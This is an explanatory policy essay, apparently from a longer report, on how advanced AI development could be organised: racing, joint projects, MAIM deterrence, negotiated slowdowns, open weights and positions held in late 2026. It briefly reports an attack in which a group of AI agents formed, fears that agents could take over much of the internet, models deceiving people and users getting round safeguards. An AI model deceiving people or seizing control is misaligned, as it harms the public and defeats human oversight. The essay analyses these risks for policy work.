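Good records let people find out what went wrong, whether one model or many agents caused it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's transcripts to work out how the group had formed. But records can contain private information, and a ruler could use them for surveillance, so developers need to control who can read them as well as who can change them.

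## Should advanced AI be built by one project or by many?

A single project would have less reason to hurry than several rivals, but fewer people could stop whoever controlled it. A few projects that inspect one another and aren't too hostile would probably be safer than a monopoly or an open race. By late 2026, governments and AI companies were discussing parts of such an arrangement but had agreed on very little that anyone could enforce.

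### Four ways to deal with everyone's AI

Aligning one AI doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, therefore looked for solutions that would cover every AI on Earth. They sorted them into four groups:

- **No advanced AI.** Governments ban it or restrict something it needs, such as new chips, which came from only about 200 factories in 2019. Turchin and colleagues think only a powerful world government could enforce a ban, and that it would be wrong to give up AI's benefits.
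- **One AI that prevents others.** The first superintelligence, or a weaker system with worldwide surveillance, stops anyone from building a rival. But shutting down another country's AI could be an act of war, and a country that expected this might attack first.
- **A network of AIs that police each other.** Together they are more capable than any rogue system. But a rogue AI might release a deadly virus before the others could react.
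- **People merged with AI.** Brain implants or software copies of human brains might leave no separate machine to align. The technology is a long way off, though, and the person at the centre could have bad aims.

The number of AIs, the number of projects and the number of powers can all differ. For example, one project could build AI for 20 governments, or a single government could control many projects. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how the race between states might end, counts a joint project of the nuclear powers as multipolar because no country in it dominates the rest. If the project had enough authority over its members, it would be a singleton instead.

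### Winning the race

People who want their own country to win the AI race usually expect one power to dominate whatever happens, and would rather it was a democracy. They also assume that the winner can control its AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine. People who expect AI to cause human extinction often forecast equally rapid progress, but don't think anyone will be able to control the result. Others expect AI to replace workers without upsetting the balance of power between states, so they have much less reason to race or to stop.

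A large lead could also make AI safer, because the leading project could use some of its extra time for safety work. Turchin and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Some later programmes were less careful. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a nuclear bomb over its own troops.

But a country in a close race can't spend its lead on safety without losing it. The author of *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* guesses that an attempt to dominate the world would avoid catastrophe only a quarter of the time, while a cooperative attempt would avoid it three-quarters of the time. The author also thinks the leading project is twice as likely to try to dominate, so the overall chance of catastrophe is:

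**2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, or about 58%**

If the leading project always chose cooperation, the figure would be 25%. These are one person's guesses, but a supporter of racing has to dispute them, because racing is safer only if it avoids catastrophe more often than cooperation does. Even then, winning wouldn't settle who controlled the AI within the winning country, where a few people might use it to stage a coup.

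### One international project

A joint project would try to end the race without letting any one country win it. In one version, the nuclear powers would move all frontier development to a single complex of data centres and inspect one another for secret programmes. The leading safety experts would then work in the same place as the people building the AI. Turchin and colleagues compare such proposals to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

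The nearest historical attempt was in 1946, when the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan failed. The Soviet Union objected to inspections and to losing its veto while the Americans still had the only atomic bombs. A joint AI project would face the same timing problem, since the leader would have to share its advantage before it could be sure nobody was cheating.

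The members would also have to decide who gave the AI its orders. Giving every country a veto might leave the project unable to respond to an emergency, while majority rule would let the majority use the AI against everyone else. With a single project, there would also be no outsiders with comparable AI to notice its mistakes.

A national project that aimed for a monopoly would be more provocative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI, partly because China would notice it and respond. The paper proposes using the threat of such a response as a deterrent.

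### Deterrence by sabotage

*Mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, assumes a world of several powerful states, any of which might dominate the others if it built superintelligence alone. No state would let a rival do this, so each threatens to sabotage any project that comes too close. A state might begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

The main attraction of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that it doesn't depend on trust. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that most AI companies have poor security. They would set the threshold for sabotage at fully autonomous AI research. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who attacked, because the sabotage stops the project.

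Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. For example, a programme might cost 10 and superintelligence might be worth 1,000 to the state that builds it. Even if sabotage works 90% of the time, racing has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90, while stopping is worth 0. Sabotage alone would deter this state only if it worked more than 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would also have to spend heavily on protection and face further escalation. If successful sabotage also brought a penalty of 200, racing would have an expected value of −90.

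Timing is another difficulty for a policy of sabotage. The researcher David Abecassis warns that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could act. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give rivals months or years. A state might also attack because it wrongly believed its rival was close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. That is true, but a policy of sabotage gives states a plan for acting on the mistake.

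Better security could make MAIM less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Some defences against model theft would also keep out saboteurs. States relying on MAIM would therefore need to agree on which defences were acceptable, or allow inspections that made sabotage less necessary.

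### A negotiated slowdown

A slowdown assumes that a few developers lead the field and can check whether the others are keeping their promises. Its best-known supporter is Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites AI's growing role in building its successors and the recent Hugging Face attack. He fears that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

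He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing suitable to study. It would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
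2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

An American slowdown could let China catch up. If the United States had a seven-month lead and progressed at half its normal speed while China did not slow down, the lead would be gone in 14 months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei therefore wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from copying. These measures may preserve the lead, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the slowdown is for everyone's benefit.

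The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a model of this problem from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the article, this ends when the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, sharing evidence about AI accidents with China might do more to end it than export controls, though the controls could still limit the damage if China wasn't persuaded.

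Checking compliance would be hard even if both countries wanted a deal. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions that others could detect from a distance and left out underground tests. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre that is training a new model looks, from outside, much like one that is answering users' questions. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier whose pace they are supposed to control. Governments could start with a narrower agreement. Amodei's proposals for China have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, and the lowest doesn't require anyone to measure the speed of research.

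A slowdown could also protect the leading companies from competition. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that the first step restricts the company making the promise, while the other two also restrict its competitors. In another industry, it adds, people would call this a cartel. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, American courts could treat such a deal as an illegal agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government could avoid some of this problem by setting the limits itself, especially if it exempted small developers far from the frontier.

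### Wide distribution

The opposite strategy is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI. It assumes a society of many AIs in which the well-behaved ones can contain the rest. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that free societies with divided power have done more for human well-being than concentrated power, which caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks anyone who wants to concentrate control of AI should provide strong evidence that AI is different.

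Openness could also make it less likely that one team secretly pulls ahead. Turchin and colleagues describe a network of AI teams that share their ideas, data and results. Teams outside the network would miss some of the benefits of sharing, and a member that stopped sharing would attract attention. However, a member could still read everyone else's work while hiding its own best discovery.

A reader of Naam's essay replied by imagining a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Naam's historical evidence is good evidence for dividing political power, but it does little to show whether a million people should have a technology that makes attack much easier than defence. The case for distributing AI depends on whether AI turns out to be such a technology.

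### Fewer developers, less haste and more power

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) gives a simple model of why fewer teams might be safer. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. The team then chooses a level of caution, also between 0 and 1, which is the chance its AI will be safe if it wins. Caution slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus caution.

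*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it is equally happy if a rival builds safe AI, and at 1 it considers this as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, each team chooses:

**caution = 1 ÷ (number of teams × enmity)**

Two completely hostile teams would each choose a caution level of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so the winning AI would have an even chance of being safe. With five such teams, the chance would be 20%. A team's caution matters only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

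Reducing hostility between teams helps as much as reducing their number and, unlike a merger, doesn't concentrate power. Five teams with an enmity of 0.25 would choose a caution of 0.8, much higher than two completely hostile teams would choose.

The model leaves out what the winner does with a safe AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unchecked winner would use it to seize permanent power, and that inspections by rivals would cut this to 5%. The table combines these invented figures with the model's results.

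| Arrangement | Chance the AI is safe | Chance the winner doesn't seize power | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked project | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Five hostile projects, no inspections | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Five friendlier projects with inspections | 80% | 95% | 76% |

A monopoly does far better than a hostile race here, but slightly worse than friendlier competition. The monopoly's 100% is also too high, since a project with no rivals could still make mistakes. If inspections couldn't restrain the winner, the friendlier group's chance would fall to 56%, making the monopoly the better choice.

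Inspections may also add danger, because teams that discover they are nearly level may cut corners to get ahead. Turchin and colleagues report that in Bostrom's analysis the race is safer when teams don't know one another's capabilities, or even their own. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting whether a project had broken the rules without revealing how capable its AI was. In the model, the first powerful AI also decides the outcome. If several AIs can coexist and contain a faulty one, having more teams is much less dangerous.

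### What restricting open weights would do

A ban on publishing the weights of highly capable models would reduce misuse but also concentrate power. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects today's most dangerous abilities to reach models that people can run on consumer hardware. He also warns that governments trying to prevent this could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees.

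Governments can restrict a model very quickly when it runs as a cloud service. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday, after the US Commerce Department sent a letter restricting foreign access. The apparent reason was a concern that users could get round the model's safeguards. No government could have done this to a model that people had already downloaded. The shutdown also showed foreign customers how easily Washington could cut them off, which gives them a good reason to want open weights.

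Suppose publishing a certain model would create a 5% yearly chance of a mass attack, and keeping it in the cloud would reduce this to 0.5%. A ban then lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the chance that a company or government abuses its control of AI from 1% to 3%, because customers and outside researchers no longer have an independent alternative. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the ban is worth having. **These numbers are also invented.**

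The result could reverse if only one country adopted the ban. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model three months later, attackers would download that one. The ban would then protect people for a quarter of the year, a benefit of about 1.1 points. The loss could still be 2 points if American businesses obeyed a law against using the foreign model and attackers ignored it. A ban that the United States and China both enforced would prevent much more misuse, but would also make the rest of the world more dependent on them.

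Delaying the release of a model's weights might be a better compromise for cyberattacks. A developer could offer the model through the cloud for several months, let defenders use it to repair their systems, and then publish the weights. Several months would be too short to prepare for biological attacks, so regulators could instead restrict models that give serious help with biological weapons and let developers publish most others.

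### Where developers and governments stood in late 2026

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared at the end of July, and Amodei used the phrase in his September essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding releases would reduce misuse, but if research continued at full speed, it would also widen the hidden gap between the companies and everyone else.

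The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

Even so, the US and Chinese governments took small steps towards cooperation. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they would hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord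 to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It could make companies' behaviour easier to see, but doesn't oblige them to slow down.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

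Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that heavy regulation would crush new companies. It also questioned the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic was paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence while encouraging others to copy its safety practices, which he considered badly inadequate.

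AI developers have acknowledged the danger of concentrated power in their own documents. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic told the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. These promises are worthwhile, but each company decides how to interpret its own document and could rewrite it.

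None of these people set out a full theory of how advanced AI will be organised, so the last column of the table is inferred from their proposals.

| Who | Position in late 2026 | Picture it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow the frontier by law and agreement, and keep China behind | A few rival developers, with a danger that a group of agents or an authoritarian state takes control |
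| Altman | Pace the frontier and admit evaluators | Several developers that can check one another |
| Musk | Continue research but withhold some releases | Powerful AI that stays in its developers' data centres |
| Trump | Win the race, with voluntary controls and talks with China | One dominant state |
| The *Global Times* | Reject the slowdown as an American attempt at monopoly | Several powers, one of which is trying to dominate |

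Other countries may be able to act on AI safety without waiting for the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, reports that more than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, could admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies' models passed safety tests and independent audits. This plan assumes a world with several centres of power. It would work best on companies that need foreign customers, and would have much less effect on a government project or a company that gained most from using its best AI itself.
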